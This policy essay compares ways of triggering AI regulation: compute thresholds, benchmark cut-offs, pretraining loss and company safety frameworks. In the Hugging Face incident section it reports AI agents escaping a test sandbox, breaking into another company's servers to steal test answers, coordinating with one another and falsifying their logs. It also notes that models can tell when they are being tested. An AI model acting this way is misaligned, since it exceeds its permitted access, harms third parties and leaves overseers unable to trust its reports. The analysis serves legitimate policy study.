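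Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. With the same methods and data, more compute usually produces a better model, but the relationship is weaker across models from different years or from companies with different methods.

Methods have improved quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many tests on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two, falling below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The first company to reach a dangerous ability might well exceed the threshold, while smaller companies that reach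 it two years later would not.

Meanwhile, the largest companies have been increasing their compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of about 20 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and none above 10<sup>26</sup>. Grok 3 became the first known model to pass 10<sup>26</sup> in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to deal with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

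These two trends call for opposite corrections. Raising the threshold keeps the list of covered models short but misses more efficient models, while lowering it covers efficient models along with many harmless ones. Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expect it to capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But the threshold would rise with the largest run, so it would miss models that reach older abilities with less compute. Officials would also need to know how much compute the largest run had used, which its developer may not want to reveal.

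### Computation after training

Developers and users can also improve a model's answers by using more inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it runs. For example, a model can reason for longer, or make a hundred attempts and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that normally takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training but might need only 10<sup>24</sup> with enough inference compute. None of the threshold regimes Ansari compares imposes duties based on inference compute.

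The total compute those multiples require depends on how many answers somebody wants. A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Using 1,000 times as much compute per answer raises that to 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A company serving the public would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after 250 million such answers, so for a popular product, training a better model may take less compute. A criminal group that needs a thousand answers would use 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Training compute could therefore considerably understate what a model can do when misuse is rare and deliberate.

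Transformer suggests counting inference compute as well. This would sacrifice one of the threshold's main advantages, because nobody knows before training how much compute users will use to run the model. Direct testing has a similar problem. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on how much compute AI agents can use changes both their measured ability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance. Testers therefore still have to decide how much compute a realistic attacker would use.

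### The Hugging Face incident

In summer 2026 a serious incident fell outside California's law, though the compute threshold may not be the reason. During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. They also falsified parts of their activity logs.

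SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. On its own, the word "threshold" could refer to training compute or to the severity of the harm.

The law's definitions favour the second reading. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

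1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
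4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported deaths or injuries at Hugging Face, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion, which leaves only the last category. The falsified logs look like deception. But the state would also have to find that the test was not designed to elicit deception and that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, and specialists could disagree about both.

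Officials' later explanations support the same conclusion. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This explanation concerns the kind of incident and would make little sense if the models had used too little compute. In November the state published recommendations for strengthening its AI laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment among the main proposals. It does not list a lower compute threshold among them, although the report also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies.

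OpenAI's request for changes fits this explanation too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to reach frontier models during training and evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Neither change would help if the models had been below the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have been covered by SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill used the same threshold and added a minimum cost of $100 million, so if Wiener is right, some other provision would have covered the incident.

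The harm definition is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the restriction on evaluations may have contributed. None of these statements includes the training compute of the models involved. If it was below 10<sup>26</sup>, the law would have excluded the incident on that ground too.

The EU's lower compute threshold would not have guaranteed a report either. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, finds important limits in the European reporting duty and argues that officials should interpret it in light of its purpose so that similar incidents do not go unreported. Even a perfectly chosen compute threshold would only identify which models the law covers, and legislators would still have to define what counts as harm.

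### What the threshold is for

Anthropic has proposed federal safety rules for large developers whose models exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he thinks the compliance costs would burden small companies more than rich ones, and noted that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP associated with leading models.

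Four days later, Kaplan's article put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10<sup>26</sup>. Measured against those models, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is less than a factor of ten below the frontier. Sacks's objection about small companies depends instead on who the rules would cover. If they apply only to large developers, a startup with little revenue would be exempt however much compute it used. Small companies that build on a large developer's model could still bear some of the compliance burden if they have to supply information about how they use it.

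Others reject compute thresholds altogether. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has called them bad policy. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether regulators should look at a model's "actual risks" instead of the number of computations. A year later, he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by compute alone. Defenders of thresholds, including Yonadav Shavit, who has studied how governments could verify training runs, see them as a filter that spares small developers.

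Transformer defends compute thresholds on the grounds that regulators cannot examine every model's actual risks. Thorough tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive, and most models are plainly harmless. A compute threshold picks out the few models that need testing, and the results determine any restrictions. Large training runs are expensive, so companies that cross the threshold can usually afford the tests. Heim and Koessler also see compute as a first filter and oppose using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

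If crossing the threshold only triggers an evaluation, flagging a harmless model wastes one evaluation, while missing a dangerous one could be disastrous, which favours a low threshold. Suppose a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> flags 30 models next year, including 6 of the 10 that are dangerous, and a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> flags 200, including 9 of the 10. The lower threshold finds three more dangerous models for 170 more evaluations, or about 57 for each. That could easily be worthwhile if an evaluation takes a small team two weeks. It looks much worse if every company above the threshold has to write a safety policy, hire auditors and file reports every year, which is the sort of burden Sacks has in mind. So disagreements about where to set the threshold may really be about what companies that cross it should have to do.

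The state laws are somewhere in between. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a harmless model above the compute threshold mainly creates paperwork. But a capable model below the threshold escapes these duties, because the laws have no second test that could cover it. Brookings reports a worry that this abrupt cutoff will lead companies to stay just below 10<sup>26</sup> operations or arrange their business to avoid the revenue condition. Kaplan's figures suggest that a company can stay below the compute threshold without losing much capability. They are not evidence that Anthropic did so to avoid regulation, since cheaper training is valuable anyway.

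Maldonado would replace the fixed number with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal agency would develop with industry and update regularly. This should track danger better, but developers would have to test their models before they could know whether the law applied. An early draft of SB 1047 compromised by also covering models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. Transformer calls such a clause "a bit of a fudge" but supports it. The SB 1047 clause would have covered efficient models, but it would also have reintroduced arguments about what a model can be expected to do.

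A regulator could also choose a different trigger for each duty. Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine before release because little other evidence is available at that stage. Incident reporting doesn't depend on prediction, so a law could require it regardless of training compute. If a model has broken into another company's servers, the break-in is better evidence of danger than the amount of compute used to train it. Most small developers would never have such an incident to report, so the requirement would place little burden on them.

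Compute thresholds have to be kept up to date. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have let officials adjust its definitions, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators removed this power while narrowing the bill and replaced it with an annual report. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it can only recommend changes to the legislature. If legislators took a year to act on it, developers would by then need only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same level of ability, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate.

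## Benchmark triggers

A compute threshold can pick out models for an official to examine, but the official still needs a way to judge the results. A benchmark trigger would base that judgment on a score. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider a model's abilities a better proxy for risk than its training compute and easier to evaluate than the risk itself, so they would make abilities a key trigger for safety measures.

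Governments and companies already rely heavily on capability tests. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has warned that capability tests are not on track to fill the role such plans give them.

### From a harm to a score

A regulator who sets a benchmark cut-off of 50 out of 100 should be able to explain which harm becomes too likely at 50. Koessler and colleagues would begin with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below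 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Experts then build a risk model, which maps the ways an AI model could lead to the harm. They use it to identify the abilities that would push the risk over the limit, and these abilities define the capability threshold. Someone designs a test for them and chooses the score that counts as reaching the threshold.

An invented example shows how the numbers connect. Suppose a regulator decides that releasing a model may add no more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage. Experts estimate that criminals would use the model for 100 attacks a year that they could not otherwise attempt, and that 1 successful attack in 500 would do that much damage. The model must then succeed in no more than 5% of attacks on real networks, because 100 × 0.05 × 1/500 = 0.01. The available test consists of 100 simulated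 networks with no active defenders. Experts estimate that defenders would stop nine out of ten attacks that succeed in the test, so a 5% success rate on real networks corresponds to 50% in the test:

cut-off = 0.01 / (100 × 0.002 × 0.1) = 0.5, or 50 of the 100 networks

| Link in the chain | In the example | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | 1 percentage point a year | How much risk is acceptable in return for the model's benefits |
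| Risk model | 100 extra attacks, 1 in 500 of the successful ones disastrous | How criminals will behave and how damage will spread |
| Capability threshold | Taking over a defended network in more than 5% of attempts | Which ability matters most and how to describe it |
| Test | 100 simulated networks | Which tasks represent that ability, and which tools the model may use |
| Cut-off score | 50 networks | How success in the test translates into success against real defenders |

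Once the cut-off is set, an official only has to compare two numbers. But if a second group of experts doubled each of the three estimates, the cut-off would fall from 50 to about 6. Officials using the same cut-off would agree with one another whichever group had set it, but they could not tell from their work which group was right.

Setting the risk threshold involves a choice about values, and technical experts have no special authority over that choice. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make it. Regulators would have to weigh harms against benefits, and decide how to treat uncertainty about both and how much the cost of safety measures should count. The other links are questions of fact, but Koessler and colleagues describe estimates of AI risk as "still highly unreliable". They therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but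 not mechanically determine them, and they warn that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Structured elicitation is one way to get estimates from people with less at stake.

A more realistic test can replace some of the guesswork. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report, describes simulations in which novices carry out the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Testers still have to judge how closely the simulation resembles a real attack, and recruiting and supervising novices takes far longer than running a program on 100 tasks.

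### A model near the cut-off

Even a well-chosen cut-off will misclassify some models by chance. Suppose a model would solve 55% of an endless supply of tasks like those in the test. On 100 of them its score will vary around 55 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. The chance that it scores below 50 is

P(score < 50) = Σ<sub>k=0…49</sub> C(100, k) × 0.55<sup>k</sup> × 0.45<sup>100−k</sup> ≈ 0.13

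where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks the model solves. A model that belongs above the line therefore falls below it in about 13% of runs. If two officials each ran the test once, they would reach opposite conclusions about this model 23% of the time, without either having made a mistake.

A regulator can average several runs, or act on scores somewhat below the cut-off. The table shows the effect of each option for this model and for a weaker one that solves 42% of tasks and so belongs below the cut-off.

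| Procedure | Model at 55% escapes | Model at 42% triggers duties |
|---|---|---|
| One run, act at 50 | 13% | 6% |
| One run, act at 45 | 2% | 31% |
| Average of five runs, act at 50 | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Average of five runs, act at 45 | Under 0.1% | 9% |

Repeated runs reduce both errors but take more computing time. A margin reduces one error and increases the other, so choosing its size means deciding how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a safe one. Neither method helps much with a model whose true rate is exactly 50%, because two officials would disagree about it roughly half the time, however many runs each averaged.

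The procedure must also set the number of runs in advance. If a developer could run the test five times and report only the lowest score, the model at 55% would have a 51% chance of avoiding the trigger.

These figures assume that each run uses fresh tasks, or that every task is equally hard for the model. Testers usually rerun the same tasks. Suppose the model solves half of all such tasks 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, for an average of 55%. About 7% of random 100-task sets would contain so many hard tasks that the model would average below 50%, however often testers reran them. Testers could correct this only by using more tasks or choosing them better.

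### Different testers and different conditions

Two testers can get different scores because they use different tests, as well as by chance. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, but each used its own set of hacking challenges. The model solved 32.5% of the American set, against 35% for the best of the other models that institute had tested, a difference of one challenge in 40. In the British set it solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges, against 29% for the best comparison model. A rule that triggered duties for any model that beat the previous best would have applied under the British results but not the American ones.

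An international network of institutes then tried to align its members' methods. In November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore led its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered ten languages and then AI agents. The network designed the agent exercise mainly to expose problems with the methods, so it is poor evidence of how often different teams would put the same model on the same side of a cut-off. Regulators need that figure, and the network could produce it by having each team test the same dozen models separately.

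Open Philanthropy distinguishes a benchmark from an evaluation, which is the whole process of measuring performance, including test conditions and grading. A law that names a benchmark and a score leaves most of the evaluation unspecified. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, could shift one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model was small and is now old, and odd formatting probably affects current models less.

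An agent's performance still depends heavily on its tools and working methods. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", which includes improving the prompts, the tools and the program that lets the model act. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that at the start of 2026, agents with low elicitation would score 54% on a test of software repairs, and the best agents, with high elicitation, would score 87%. On these forecasts, the tester's effort would have decided whether an agent reached a 70% cut-off. AISI also found that agents show more ability when given larger compute budgets.

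Benchmark scores can also differ between versions of the same model. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, AISI found a substantial gap on some hacking tests between an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and the version Anthropic launched in April. A regulator who relied on a score from February would have been judging a different version from the one launched.

Developers usually want high scores, which help them sell models. Under a benchmark trigger, they would want a low score on the official test, and could get one without falsifying results by using a plain prompt, few tools and a short time limit. A procedure can prevent this by specifying all three, which would also make it more reliable. But attackers can use better tools than the regulation specifies, and each time those tools improved, the official score would fall further behind what the model can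 do. The alternative is to require the developer's best effort and have a specialist judge whether it was good enough.

Testers must also decide how to count successes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they solved 100% of the families at least once. But when correct answers were required across both repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. A 90% cut-off would have caught all five models under the first two rules but missed most of them under the strictest, where their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

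Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at simple things in general. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Still, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time matters for judging danger, because attackers often need only one success. A model that completes an attack in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of completing it at least once in 20. A safeguard has to work every time, and one that blocks 99% of harmful requests has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. A regulator should therefore count any success in a test of dangerous ability and any failure in a test of safeguards.

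Testing for perfect consistency requires error-free questions, because one wrong answer in the key would make a perfect model fail. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised older benchmarks for this purpose and looked for the hardest one on which each model could score 100%.

### Whether the score measures the ability

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Many benchmarks lacked a clear or agreed definition of the ability in question, and only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. Most such papers are meant to show which of two models is better. A legal cut-off needs more than a ranking because it attaches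 consequences to the score itself.

Some benchmarks contain mistakes. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has errors in around 6.5% of its questions, so the newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at about 93%. A trigger at 95% would catch only models that had learned the test's wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder test, also has defective questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) notes that people usually assume such errors are small and evenly spread, which leaves it unclear how much a difference in scores reflects a difference in ability.

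Correct answers can also mislead. In SWE-bench Verified, AI agents repair faults in real software, and automatic tests check the repairs. METR asked the software's maintainers about the repairs that passed, and according to its *Notes* they would have rejected roughly half. Anyone who read the scores as a measure of useful work would overestimate the agents. Anyone assessing danger could easily make the opposite error and underestimate them, because criminals can use code that is too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

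Statistical checks do not always settle whether a benchmark is valid. Structural checks examine how scores relate to each other, for example by using factor analysis to see whether one underlying ability explains them all. Predictive checks include estimating a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the rest. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied both kinds to benchmarks of economic tasks and got conflicting results. Neither kind would establish that a score tracks danger, because regulators have no independent record of danger to compare it with.

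Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's *Notes* report that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their conduct from tests of their ability, often because something in the environment looks fake. Keeping a benchmark's questions secret, as the US government does with its classified hacking benchmark, prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

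### Tests that models outgrow

The best model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the score. If a legislator in 2020 had set a regulatory trigger at 80%, which might have seemed far off, it would have taken effect within three years, for a model that caused no catastrophe, and would now apply to nearly every serious product. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

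Saturation matters most for the claim that a model is safe. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk stays below some limit. A test can't show this once models beat it, and two OpenAI models have beaten AISI's hardest practice network. Regulators could keep the trigger and replace the tasks, but they would then need a way to decide whether 50% on the new test means the same as 50% on the old one.

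METR's "time horizon" was meant to provide a scale that would outlast any one set of tasks. METR times people on each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log h − log t)</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This horizon measures the human labour the model can replace, though the model may finish the work much faster than a person would. Regulators might like a unit that a judge can understand, such as hours.

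Time-horizon estimates are too imprecise for a sharp cut-off. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An 8-hour trigger would fall well inside that interval. The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons double every four months. At that rate, the interval spans about 14 months of progress.

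The next generation of models exceeded the range that METR's tasks could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, again with a very wide interval, because few of the tasks were long enough to show where the model would start to fail. METR had tested an early version of the model. For the launched version, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* used other benchmark scores to predict 40.3 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks could confirm. An official could conclude that the model had crossed an 8-hour trigger, but could not determine whether it had crossed a 40-hour one.

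The time humans take to complete a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. A rule that tightened requirements at each tenfold increase would treat small and large advances alike.

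METR can extend the scale by adding longer tasks, but someone has to time people doing them. A participant in the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimated that METR's existing, incomplete human timings took several researcher-years of work, and expected the effort to grow exponentially. The participant also predicted that validity would fall as tasks lengthened, since most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours depend on other people and events that a test leaves out.

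*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest update, which came out in November. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. This result helps show what models still do badly, but no program could have graded the designs. A regulator who adopted such a task would again depend on the experts whose judgment the benchmark was supposed to replace.

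### Pretraining loss as a single measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a measure that needs no tasks or graders. Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy, measures how poorly a newly pretrained model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and both are lower for better models. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

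Loss appeals to regulators because it is reliable. Two officials who ran the same model on the same text would get almost exactly the same number, and if the text is long enough, chance has very little effect on the result. Loss can also be measured straight after pretraining, before the developer has finished the model. It cannot fall forever, because no text is perfectly predictable, but it does not bunch up near a limit as test scores do near their maximum.

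Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and has published OpenAI's figures as a first step. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

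OpenAI measured loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on code from its own files that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

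Models can move quickly between limits that look far apart. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

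Losses are harder to compare between companies than between one company's models. Models divide text into tokens differently, and loss is an average per token. If the logarithms for a passage add up to 1,000, a model that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.00, and a model that divides it into 800 has a loss of 1.25, although they predicted the passage equally well. A regulator can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead. It would also need a common text that no company had trained on. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply, but Anthropic had measured them on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

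Kaplan's main objection concerns validity. Pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards, including skill at scientific problems and coding. He compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. oaoage gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
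|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before it answers, and it scores 15.5 points higher on the index than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. The index is built from benchmarks and shares their faults, but measurement error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period, with little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

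The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026 without a similar break in the trend of two capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use additional output.

How much a limit on loss would slow progress depends on how fast models improve without any fall in loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download:

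1. He calculated each underlying model's perplexity on recent text and code, corrected for differences in how models divide text into tokens.
2. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and its release date.
3. The equation gave a gain of 6.9 points a year between models with the same perplexity.
4. The best open-weight models of the period had improved by 13.3 points a year in total, and 6.9 / 13.3 is 52%.

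The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would, because the models in the study came from companies that were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, those companies would put more of their money into everything else. Kaplan expects this too, and thinks pushing development towards reinforcement learning could make it more dangerous.

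Companies could also evade a limit directly. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other. Less obvious changes to the training data or the format of the test might raise a model's measured loss without making it less capable. An auditor would need to know how the company normally trains its models to recognise such a change.

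Kaplan would instead combine several measures, covering a model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure consistently. Using loss also leaves open which number should be the limit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A company could promise today to pause at a loss of 0.70, and an auditor could check whether it did, but the choice of 0.70 over 0.74 would still be based on an expert's forecast.

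## Company safety frameworks as a test of written thresholds

Since 2023, AI companies have set limits for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capability thresholds to tests and safeguards. Anthropic published the first, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed. The companies expressed most of their thresholds in words, and wrote most of them before they had a model that might cross them. Their experience once such models arrived is therefore direct evidence of whether experts can say in advance what would make a model too dangerous.

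The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a system borrowed from biology laboratories. Models at the time were at ASL-2, and a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would need the stricter safeguards of ASL-3. Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, with enough margin to give warning before a sixfold increase in effective training compute.

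A year later Anthropic listed where it had fallen short. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field the tests did not establish the promised sixfold margin. Unlike the missed deadline, which was easy to detect, the margin depended on predicting abilities further ahead than anyone could with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, extended the testing interval to six months and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

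### From a threshold to a decision

In spring 2025 one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Somebody still had to decide what "significantly" meant. The technical report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 shows how it did this for one biological test:

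1. Staff estimated how likely attacks were and how many people they might kill. They concluded that a fivefold improvement in an attacker's performance would add significant risk, and that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would be acceptable.
2. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed.
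3. Graders gave the internet group an average of 25% and the Claude group 63%, an improvement of about 2.5 times.
4. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out.

An official applying the 2.8 cut-off mechanically would have passed the model on this test. But each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, the improvement could have been as small as 1.3 times (50/38) or as large as 6.3 times (76/12), so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below either cut-off. Anthropic considered this result alongside other tests and resolved the doubt in favour of caution.

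The safeguards included classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Eight days before activating them, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement. The policy had previously exempted the company from protecting against only one group of insiders, highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence, and the new version extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders. The capability threshold was unchanged, but a model that crossed it now required less protection.

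### Four companies' thresholds

The other companies' frameworks described similar dangers in early 2025, but with differences that matter for a model near the line.

| Company | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
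| Google DeepMind | People with few resources | Cause mass casualties, with a substantial increase in their ability to do so |
| Meta ("critical") | People of low, moderate or high skill, depending on the weapon | Carry out a complete catastrophic scenario that they could not carry out without the model |

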